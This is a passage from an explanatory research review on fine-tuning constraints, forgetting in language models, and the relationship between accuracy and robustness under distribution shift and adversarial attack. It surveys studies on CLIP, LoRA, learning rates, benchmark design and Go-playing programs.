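Full fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy by almost 10 points on ImageNet but lowered it by almost 5 on the shifted datasets. The losses were concentrated in the harder datasets. Accuracy fell from 77.7% to 65.4% on ImageNet-A but rose on ImageNet-V2. The averaged model beat both the original and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and on the average of the shifted datasets, but it recovered only part of CLIP's original effective robustness on ImageNet-V2.

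Averaging the weights of two neural networks normally produces a useless network. It works here because the fine-tuned model was trained starting from the original's weights, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Averaging also helps only if the original can already do the task.

The same work also tests a single constraint more cleanly. With a smaller CLIP model and ten passes through the data, learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under distribution shift differed by as much as 8 points. This is close to what the third premise predicts for models with equal measured performance. Andreassen and colleagues had found the learning rate unimportant, perhaps because they tracked how robustness generally changed during fine-tuning rather than comparing finished models on such severe shifts.

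Wortsman and colleagues also tried penalizing squared distance from the original weights, but no penalty strength matched the best results from averaging. Apparently, training can be unconstrained as long as the final weights are sensible.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averaged the weights of an early fine-tuning checkpoint, which gave more varied answers, with those of a later checkpoint, which did better on its first attempts. Reinforcement learning that started from the averaged model reached higher accuracy with less data than when it started from either checkpoint.

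### Whether KL divergence predicts forgetting

Studies of language models mostly measure forgetting. They test a fine-tuned model on subjects unrelated to its new task, which is a broader test than whether a classifier recognizes sketches, and the losses can be much larger. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), supervised fine-tuning lowered general-ability scores by an average of 33.2 points.

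Shenfeld and colleagues also trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, some from worked examples and others by reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. At similar accuracy on the new task, the reinforcement-learning models kept nearly all their earlier ability, while the others lost much of it, most sharply in mathematics. KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% for the small network in their experiment with digits and clothing.

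A correlation could arise because both quantities grow with training, so Shenfeld and colleagues intervened on the training labels. For the digit task, they identified the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions and used them for supervised training. The resulting network forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning, so the choice of labels mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

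Later results are mixed. *GFT* (2026) found the same ordering in a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, where supervised training produced the largest KL divergence and the most forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, the correlation across all models, methods and datasets was 0.52, which explains only about 27% of the variation, and some models that had moved further forgot less. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. However, each of these correlations is based on six fine-tuned models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

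The proof in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* suggests why the relationship might be unreliable. For a reward between 0 and 1,

loss on the old task ≤ √(KL / 2)

where KL covers whole answers to the old task's prompts. For answers of 200 tokens that have each moved by 0.001 nats on average, KL is 0.2 and the loss can be at most 32 points. The KL divergence on the new task does not appear in the bound, so it can be a poor guide when the two tasks differ.

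Reinforcement learning does not always protect old abilities either. *CFA* (2026) reports that text-only models forgot little (0.1% in one case), but that vision-language models had severe losses on their worst-affected tasks. It also reports that standard reporting hid these losses.

### Small steps and clipped updates

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) compared learning rates in four language models with about a billion parameters each. At the same training loss, runs with higher learning rates had forgotten more. The proposed explanation is that a longer step changes the model's internal features in proportion to its length but lowers the loss by less than that proportion. For example, if a step of length 1 lowers the loss by 0.10 and a step of length 2 lowers it by 0.16, then lowering the loss by 0.8 takes eight short steps,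 with a total length of 8, or five long ones, with a total length of 10.

Matching on training loss does not ensure equal performance on new examples of the task, which Rofin and colleagues deliberately left aside. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives both sides of the comparison. It adds clipping to supervised training, much as PPO does to reinforcement learning:

| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Following instructions |
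|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.3% | 73.9% |
| Ordinary training, learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 22.1% | 54.4% |
| Ordinary training, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 21.3% | 68.9% |
| Clipped training, learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 22.5% | 71.3% |

The loosest version forgot by far the most, yet it scored at most one point higher in mathematics than the ordinary run with a lower learning rate, and no higher than the clipped version. This fits the third premise but gives little support to the first. It also suggests that the learning rate caused most of the forgetting, since lowering it recovered 14.5 of the 19.5 points lost. The clipped runs also used smaller batches, so clipping may not explain all of the remaining improvement.

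*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found a more conventional trade-off in Llama-3.1-8B, where higher learning rates could improve the new skill but substantially reduced the old ones. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that a lower learning rate did more harm to instruction following in short runs on Qwen3-14B-Base. After one pass at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the score for following instructions fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. At 10⁻⁵ it fell to 40.5%, and a second pass barely changed it. The runs at the lower rate were also worse at mathematics. A low learning rate can evidently leave a model with its old behaviour disrupted and the new behaviour not yet learned.

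### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts the form of the change instead of its size. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B:

new W = W + scale × A × B

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A and B together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the matrix can change, so each increase in rank loosens the constraint.

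Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. After fine-tuning on programming exercises, LoRA models with ranks of 16, 64 and 256 solved 35.8%, 41.7% and 49.8% of test problems, while full fine-tuning peaked at 49.7%. On three benchmarks of common sense and elementary science, full fine-tuning fell to an average of 41.4%, compared with 50.9% for LoRA at rank 64. The programming results therefore fit the hypothesis at low ranks, but at rank 256 LoRA matched full fine-tuning's score and still forgot less. In mathematics, full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

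Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, argue that this comparison was incomplete. Biderman and colleagues used the learning rate that gave the best performance on the new task, but full fine-tuning can forget less at a lower rate. Liu and colleagues tried many rates on GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. For every LoRA model, they found a fully fine-tuned one that learned at least as much and forgot less. The best results came from the optimiser used in pretraining. At equal performance on the new task, models fine-tuned with plain gradient descent forgot considerably more, although that method had produced the more noise-resistant image classifiers in Ma and colleagues' comparison.

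LoRA constrains a model, but a lower learning rate may protect against forgetting just as well and more simply. This isn't settled for every architecture. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared models based on RoBERTa, an older text encoder, that were matched for accuracy on the new task, and those trained with LoRA still forgot less. At high learning rates, however, they could forget more than fully fine-tuned models. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), LoRA cut BERT's forgetting from 19.9% to 0.6%, but also lowered its final average accuracy from 64.5% to 59.5%.

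### Catastrophic overtraining

The damage also depends on the starting model. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in OLMo-1B's pretraining to follow instructions, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was about 3% worse at following instructions and 2% worse on a set of science questions. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, although the losses were modest. They did not find it in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens.

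To study more extreme cases, they pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on up to 128 billion tokens. Longer training made the models better but also more sensitive, so that random noise of a fixed size in the weights did more harm. Their theory explains why using a two-layer linear network of width d. Learning a feature of strength σ removes an error of σ². But it also gives noise with standard deviation γ something to disturb in each layer, which adds 2dγ²σ. The net change in error is

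(2dγ² − σ) × σ

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning features stronger than 0.5 improves the disturbed network, and learning weaker ones makes it worse. Networks of this kind learn their strongest features first, so additional training eventually makes the disturbed network worse.

A penalty for moving away from the pretrained model delays that point but makes the model fit the new task less well. Suppose the old task needs a feature strength of 1 and the new one needs 3. With equal weight on the new task and the penalty, training settles on 2. The squared error on the old task is then 1, instead of 4 without the penalty, but the error on the new task rises from 0 to 1. This trade-off is real, but the example forces it by using one number for both tasks, whereas a language model can often tell from the prompt which task it faces.

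Rofin and colleagues attribute much of the forgetting to another part of pretraining, the usual lowering of the learning rate towards the end. A lower rate lets the model settle where the loss curves more sharply. For a loss of (h/2) × w², where h is the curvature, each step multiplies w by 1 − (learning rate × h), so training is stable only if h is below 2 / learning rate. Cutting the rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises that limit from 2,000 to 20,000. In SmolLM3-3B, whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining, both sharpness and forgetting during later fine-tuning jumped when the rate began to fall.

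Here, contrary to the hypothesis, a tighter limit on step size made the model more fragile in the next stage. Rofin and colleagues caution that the evidence is correlational. Falling learning rates also can't fully explain the fragility, because Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all their small models and still found that sensitivity grew with the number of tokens. But changing pretraining seems to help. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends omitting the decay, and *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) controls sharpness directly.

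### Narrow data

Some of the lost robustness probably comes from the fine-tuning data and would occur even under a tight constraint. Wortsman and colleagues trained only CLIP's last layer, which kept its features fixed, but the model still lost nearly all its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. The new layer had learned from ImageNet photographs alone which features to rely on.

The source of the fine-tuning examples affects how much a language model forgets. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned two models on solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B-IT, which comes from a different family, forgot much more broadly than Qwen3-14B-Base. On GPQA's hard science questions, the fine-tuned Qwen model even beat the models trained by reinforcement learning. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) reduced forgetting by mixing general web text back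 in. This broader data limited forgetting as a constraint would, but it could also improve performance on the new task, which constraints usually reduce.

Fine-tuning can also add robustness that pretraining failed to provide. Models that analyse tissue slides often pick up differences between hospitals' stains and scanners. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) measured how one such model, Phikon-v2, grouped slides, on an index where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match. Before fine-tuning, the groups matched the hospital at 0.46 and the presence of cancer spread at 0.00. Afterwards, they matched the biological class at 0.67. Every model's overall ranking on ordinary tasks improved, and eight of the ten most robust models were fine-tuned. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*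 (2026) found similar gains across all its models on two benchmarks, although several models' confidence estimates became less accurate. A constraint that kept these models close to their pretrained state would have preserved their reliance on the hospital's equipment.

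## Accuracy and robustness in classifiers

The third premise is that, at equal measured performance, a less constrained system loses more when conditions change. Image classifiers provide the most evidence, because researchers have trained thousands of them on the same data and tested them on many kinds of images that differ from it. Most of that evidence is against the premise when the differences are unrelated to the classifier's weaknesses. The evidence supports the premise much better when an attacker chooses the inputs.

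### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on ordinary test data with its accuracy on shifted data. They used the probit scale, which resembles the logit scale and expresses an accuracy as a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. For most shifts, the models fell close to a straight line. R² in the table is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for:

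| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes, with photographs from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
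| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

Miller and colleagues also varied regularisation, optimiser settings and training time. Changing these settings moved models along the line, whereas the less regularised models should have fallen below it if looser constraints made them brittle. The pattern held for shifts including fog, satellite images and new versions of CIFAR-10. An R² of 0.99 still leaves room for small effects. If accuracy on shifted data varies between models with a standard deviation of 15 points, predictions from the line can still be off by about 1.5 points.

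A simple model explains why such lines appear. Suppose the examples of two classes form round clouds in d dimensions, with centres at μ and −μ and a spread of σ. A linear classifier with weights θ is right with probability Φ(m), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

m = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

The shift multiplies μ by α and the spread by γ, and adds a movement of length β in a random direction Δ. The new value is

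m′ = (α/γ) × m + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. With 10,000 dimensions, the last bracket is typically about 0.01, so every classifier lies close to the line m′ = (α/γ) × m, regardless of how engineers trained it. If α/γ is 0.7, an accuracy of 90% falls to 81.5%, and 99% falls to 94.8%.

This works only if the shift is unrelated to the classifier. If an adversary chooses Δ to point directly opposite θ, the last bracket becomes −1, and the classifier can fall far below the line. A shift that reverses a shortcut many classifiers share can also break the pattern, even though it doesn't target any particular classifier.

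The pattern may explain why special training methods have often disappointed. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, each drawn from several sources. Carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the best methods designed to cope with new sources. Some of those methods constrain what a network can learn, so the result is further evidence that adding a constraint doesn't reliably add robustness.

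### Larger models and mastered tasks

Dünkel and colleagues used generated images that change gradually in weather or style to study whether larger models are more robust because of their size or because they are more accurate to begin with. Among the DeiT3 vision transformers, larger models generally did better on shifted images. But after the researchers controlled for in-distribution accuracy, the correlation between size and shifted accuracy was −0.358. They conclude that the larger models did better because of their higher in-distribution accuracy.

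This family contains only five sizes, and the answer may depend on how one measures the starting score. The smallest and largest models both scored about 92% on generated images with no shift, but at the strongest shift the smallest scored 77% and the largest 81%. Design also matters. A ConvNeXt network scored 93% without a shift, two points more than a DeiT3 of similar size, but both scored 79% at the strongest shift.

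Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that language models become more robust on a task as they get better at it. They tested nine models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, using 24 versions of each question that varied the wording, the worked examples, the randomness of the output and stray characters in the prompt. A model counted as robust on a question only if all 24 answers agreed. Average performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On IMDB, where the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative, models scored 95% to 97% and answered consistently on 81% to 94% of the reviews.

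If each answer had an independent 96% chance of being right, all 24 answers to a question would be right only 38% of the time. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues therefore argue that mastering a task makes a model more robust than it would be by chance. But questions differ in difficulty. A model that always gets 92% of them right and guesses correctly half the time on the rest also averages 96%, and it is consistent on at least 92%. Consistency above 38% shows that errors cluster on certain questions, but not that mastery causes robustness.

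The strong correlation also comes partly from comparing easy datasets with hard ones. The third premise concerns models with equal scores, and one pair with nearly equal scores is an exception to the correlation. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in performance, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. The study tested only mild changes to prompts and included no closed models or deliberate attacks. In the agent reliability study described earlier, which covered longer tasks, consistency did not rise steadily with ability.

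### Where the correlation breaks

Miller and colleagues found a clear exception in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals used to test tumour classifiers. Among models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals they had trained on, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove this variation, and altering the training images more heavily only reduced it.

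Random noise on CIFAR-10 images was another exception, with an R² of only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, R² rose to 0.93. Their theory predicts this difference and also identifies a case in which a constraint helps.

Consider a classifier with two features. The first averages +1 or −1, depending on the class, and has a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.2 or −0.2 but has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so it is the more reliable of the two. The most accurate linear classifier gives the second feature 20 times as much weight as the first. A penalty on large weights can instead make the two weights equal:

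| Classifier | Ordinary data | Variance of both features doubled | Noise of variance 1 added to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on ordinary data | 98.7% | 94.3% | 59.8% |
| Equal weights | 88.4% | 80.1% | 75.5% |

When the noise has the same pattern as the data, the unconstrained classifier remains more accurate. When the noise is equal in both features, it obscures the feature with little natural variation, and the penalty improves accuracy. Constraints on weights can therefore protect against a particular kind of shift, but they reduce ordinary accuracy. Miller and colleagues also found that the strength of weight decay changed the relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift when they fine-tuned pretrained models on wildlife photographs.

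The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can also be negative. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of ten networks pretrained on Camelyon17, using ten random seeds for each and one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every pretrained network, the versions with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse at the new hospital. The differences in in-distribution accuracy were small, but the pattern became obvious when the researchers trained a wider range of models with a method that encouraged reliance on different features. In some plots, accuracy at the new hospital rose and then fell as in-distribution accuracy increased, which suggests that fitting the training hospitals more closely helps up to a point and then does harm. In that range, stopping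 training early would be a useful constraint.

Teney and colleagues showed how earlier studies could have missed the downward trends, which disappeared when they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all the pretrained networks together. They also found inverse relationships, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds, which shows birds against backgrounds that usually match their habitat. Choosing the model with the highest ordinary accuracy meant accepting lower accuracy on shifted data, so a team that selects models this way would pass over the more robust ones.

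A weak correlation between ordinary accuracy and robustness doesn't always mean that the two conflict, though. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared 3,000 vision transformers. Within each group of designs, ordinary accuracy spanned only 1.39 points on average, while accuracy on shifted data spanned 3.80 points on average and up to 11.85. When ordinary accuracy varies so little, it can't predict much. The study shows that an engineer choosing among designs with similar ordinary accuracy could gain or lose several points of robustness through the design alone, and that this range widens as the shift gets stronger. Wider internal representations generally improved robustness.

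Errors in the training labels are one possible cause of a real conflict between accuracy and robustness. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between the two negative. To fit a wrong label, a classifier needs something that sets that example apart, and irrelevant features can provide it. Fitting the label may do little harm on ordinary data but cause errors when those features change.

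A classifier can also be useful in new conditions by recognising unfamiliar inputs and leaving them to a person. This ability doesn't follow accuracy closely either. Xiong et al., in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that newer versions of the models in torchvision, a popular software library, were more accurate but much worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They traced the problem to how the newer training recipes alter images, and correcting this improved detection while keeping accuracy high. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 ImageNet models and found that detection improved with accuracy at first, then declined slightly. Most of the models at the low end were adversarially trained, so this constraint did not make them good at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

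### Whether the benchmarks test the right shifts

Average accuracy on shifted data can rise even if accuracy falls on most of the images. Suppose one model scores 70% in-distribution and a second scores 80%. On 77% of the shifted images, the first scores 60% and the second 58%, but on the remaining 23%, the first scores 50% and the second 70%. Across all the shifted images, the first then scores about 58% and the second about 61%.

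Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such hidden groups. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and used an algorithm to select shifted examples on which models with better ordinary accuracy tended to perform worse. On 71,433 chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and performance on the new X-rays was 0.86 overall, but −0.60 on a selected 55,000 of them (77%). Patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs were more common in the selected group.

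The researchers tested the selected examples on models that had played no part in the search, which makes it less likely that the algorithm found a negative correlation by luck. Images chosen at random still showed a strong positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images showed almost none, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. The groups varied greatly in size. In PACS, which tests whether models trained on photographs and other styles recognise sketches, the largest clearly negative group contained only 6% of the images. A correlation of −0.60 doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost, as the two-point fall in the invented example illustrates.

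In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many benchmarks never change the shortcuts in a way that harms models, so they can't show whether avoiding shortcuts helps. They derive conditions under which a shift does reveal reliance on shortcuts, and prove that the strong positive correlation disappears under those conditions. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example. A model learned to recognise a collapsed lung partly from the chest tube used to treat it. The tube would still help at another hospital that X-rays patients after treatment, but relying on it could be disastrous for patients who haven't been diagnosed yet.

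*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how severe the failure can be in an artificial test. Shape determined the right answer, while colour matched it 98% of the time in training and 2% afterwards. An ordinarily trained classifier reached nearly 99% accuracy in training, then fell to 14% when the colour match changed. A classifier restricted to shape stayed near 85% in both conditions. That restriction is a very tight constraint, and all four premises hold in this test.

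But this test reverses the shortcut completely. If researchers keep only benchmarks on which accuracy fails to predict robustness, they will learn what can go wrong but not how often. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural disruptions, such as a pandemic, that change shortcuts without being designed to defeat a model. If a team expects changes like a new camera or a later year, the original benchmarks may still be the better guide.

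Teaching a model to ignore shortcuts may make it less accurate on ordinary images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models on images with misleading cues. As the share of such images rose, both models became more accurate on images with kinds of misleading cues they had not trained on, but less accurate on ordinary images. But each added image replaced an ordinary one, so part of the loss may come from training on fewer ordinary images. Training can also discourage shortcuts without tightening a constraint. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that larger learning rates, which loosen a stability constraint, made networks more robust to shortcuts.

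### Data as a source of robustness

CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, loses about 6 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, while most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tests five possible reasons for the difference: the amount of training data, its variety, training with captions, using text to name the classes at test time, and the training objective.

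To isolate the effect of captions, the researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. The captions added almost no effective robustness. The researchers also trained a model without a language model on a more varied set of 15 million Flickr photographs, assigning classes by simple word matches in the captions. It performed about as well as a model trained CLIP-style on the same photographs.

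Earlier work had shown that training on random subsets of the same data changes accuracy but not effective robustness, so the amount of data alone could not explain CLIP's advantage. Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of the training data accounts for nearly all of it. The models in the caption experiments reached at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, far below the best models, but the conclusion fits what happens in fine-tuning. A constraint can preserve robustness that a model gained from broad data but can't create it.

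*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that huge web datasets may already contain the styles used in the tests. A sketch is a new kind of image for a network trained only on photographs, but perhaps not for CLIP. Some of CLIP's apparent robustness may therefore be ordinary in-distribution performance over a much wider range of images. This makes no difference to someone who needs to classify sketches, but it matters for conditions that the web doesn't cover.

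Adding relevant data can help smaller networks too. Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal parts ImageNet and their generated images. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R, the set of artistic renditions, rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.2% to 78.1%.

### When an adversary chooses the input

The best case for the third premise comes from deliberate attacks. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a task in which any very accurate classifier must be fragile. One strong feature is always +1 or −1 and matches the right answer 95% of the time. Many weak features each have a standard deviation of 1 and an average slightly above or below zero, depending on the class.

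If 900 independent, normally distributed features each have a mean of +0.1 or −0.1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1, any one of them gives the right answer only 54% of the time. Their average has a standard deviation of 1/30, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and it gives the right answer 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore use the weak features.

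If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.2, a classifier that uses only the strong feature stays at 95% accuracy, because the change is too small to flip that feature's sign. But the attacker can shift the weak features' average from +0.1 to −0.1, which makes them look exactly like those of the other class. A classifier that relies on them is then right only 0.13% of the time.

A more sophisticated classifier can't avoid the problem. In ordinary data, the strong feature conflicts with the class suggested by the weak ones in 5% of cases, and following the strong feature in those cases is an error. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes errors in only 1% of cases, so it can follow the strong feature in at most one-fifth of these conflicts. The attack creates the same kind of conflict in 95% of cases, but now following the strong feature is correct. The classifier can't distinguish these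 conflicts from ordinary ones, so it is right in at most one-fifth of them, or 19% of all cases.

In the remaining 5%, the strong feature is wrong, and after the attack the weak ones agree with it. The classifier is right there only if it also makes errors on ordinary cases in which all the features agree. Using up its allowance of errors on those would gain it less than using it on conflicts, so 19% remains the maximum. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p, where p is at least one-half,

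accuracy under attack ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × ordinary error rate

With p at 95%, the bound is 19 times the ordinary error rate:

| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

More data or a larger network would not help, because the bound applies to every possible classifier. The last few points of accuracy come from features that the attacker can reverse.

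In real classifiers, good performance on other tasks only weakly predicts accuracy under attack. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested 118 vision models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Average performance on engineering benchmarks, which include distorted and out-of-distribution images, explained at most 27% of the variation in accuracy under attack. The strongest setting they tried let the attack change each pixel value by only 1/255 of its full range, and at that setting the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

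### Whether real images force the trade-off

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that image datasets aren't structured like that example. They measured the distance between images with different labels as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest such pair in the training data was 0.21 apart, while a standard attack changes each value by at most 0.031. An image changed by that much is still at least 0.18 from every original image of another class. If classes are separated in this way, some smooth function can classify all the images correctly before and after an attack.

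However, separation between the images in a dataset is weaker evidence than it seems that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness can be avoided. In the task with 900 weak features, two examples from opposite classes will almost certainly differ by more than 2 in at least one feature, and 2 is ten times what the attacker can change. A sample from that task would therefore pass the same separation test, even though the trade-off there is unavoidable. The trade-off depends on whether the attack makes images of one class indistinguishable from those of another, which can't be determined from distances between examples.

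Human vision is better evidence. People usually recognise an attacked image without difficulty, so there is an accurate and robust way to classify most such images. Training a network to find it is harder. Yang and colleagues found that existing methods either failed to make networks smooth enough or produced networks whose robustness did not carry over well from training images to new ones.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a reason why smoothness may require very large models. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function gives nearly the same output almost everywhere. If its Lipschitz constant is L, the chance that its output differs from the average by a fixed amount is roughly exp(−d/L²), where d is the number of input dimensions. To match n noisy labels, it has to do this about n times, which has a chance of roughly exp(−nd/L²).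 A network with P parameters can represent about exp(P) meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to succeed only if P is at least about nd/L². Leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives

L ≥ √(nd / P)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each. About 50,000 parameters could be enough to fit the labels, but the bound on L would be about 55. Lowering it to 1 would take about 154 million parameters. These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The law applies to networks that fit the labels more closely than the noise in them justifies, so a smaller network can still be smooth if it leaves some labels unfitted. At a fixed size, then, limiting sensitivity makes it harder to fit the training data, but a larger network can reduce this conflict.

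Progress on CIFAR-10 fits this account. An adversarially trained network by Madry and colleagues (2018) had about 87% ordinary accuracy and 44% accuracy under AutoAttack, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached about 94% ordinary accuracy and 74% under the same attack, using a much larger network and many generated training images. Both accuracies rose together, so much of the earlier trade-off was avoidable. *MeanSparse* (Amini and colleagues, 2024) raised accuracy under attack to 75% and reached 62% on ImageNet with changes of up to 4/255.

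Ordinary training brings CIFAR-10 accuracy close to 100%, but accuracy under attack is about 75%. Bartoldson and colleagues project that accuracy under attack will level off at about 90%, and estimate that people would do no better. The gap between 75% and 90% could still be closed, but the rest is unavoidable because some attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer fits.

A mathematical study described by the University of Iowa (2026) also attributes much of the problem to trained networks. It shows that a network can be far less robust in the worst case than the best possible classifier for the same task, because training leads it to use only a small subset of the meaningful features. This weakness can grow with the number of input dimensions.

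### Unusual opponents in Go

Superhuman programs for the board game Go have a similar weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained attacking programs against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attackers won the great majority of their games against it, even though human amateurs could beat them. Their most effective strategy led KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, which it wrongly evaluated as safe until the group could no longer be saved. A strong human player learned the strategy and used it to win without a computer's help.

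KataGo had become superhuman by playing against itself, and the positions this attack creates rarely arise between strong players. Its developers then added examples of the attack to its training. This helped against the original attackers, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that newly trained attackers could still win, sometimes with variations on the same idea. Repeated rounds of attack and retraining did not solve the problem, and neither did switching to a different kind of network.

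Nobody removed a constraint from KataGo, so these games don't test the third premise directly. They do show that a system can perform very well against normal opponents and still have a severe weakness, and that training on known failures may not protect against the next one. In Go, a player can in principle be both strong and robust, because a perfect player in a winning position would beat every opponent, however strange.

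### Forced and avoidable trade-offs

A trade-off is unavoidable when the same information raises the ordinary score and later misleads the system. In the colour test, shape alone supports about 85% accuracy, so a classifier can do better in training only by using colour, and it loses accuracy when the link between colour and label reverses. The weak features play the same role as colour in the example by Tsipras and colleagues. Neither a larger model nor more data from the same source removes the conflict. An engineer has to estimate how likely a reversal is and decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up to protect against it.

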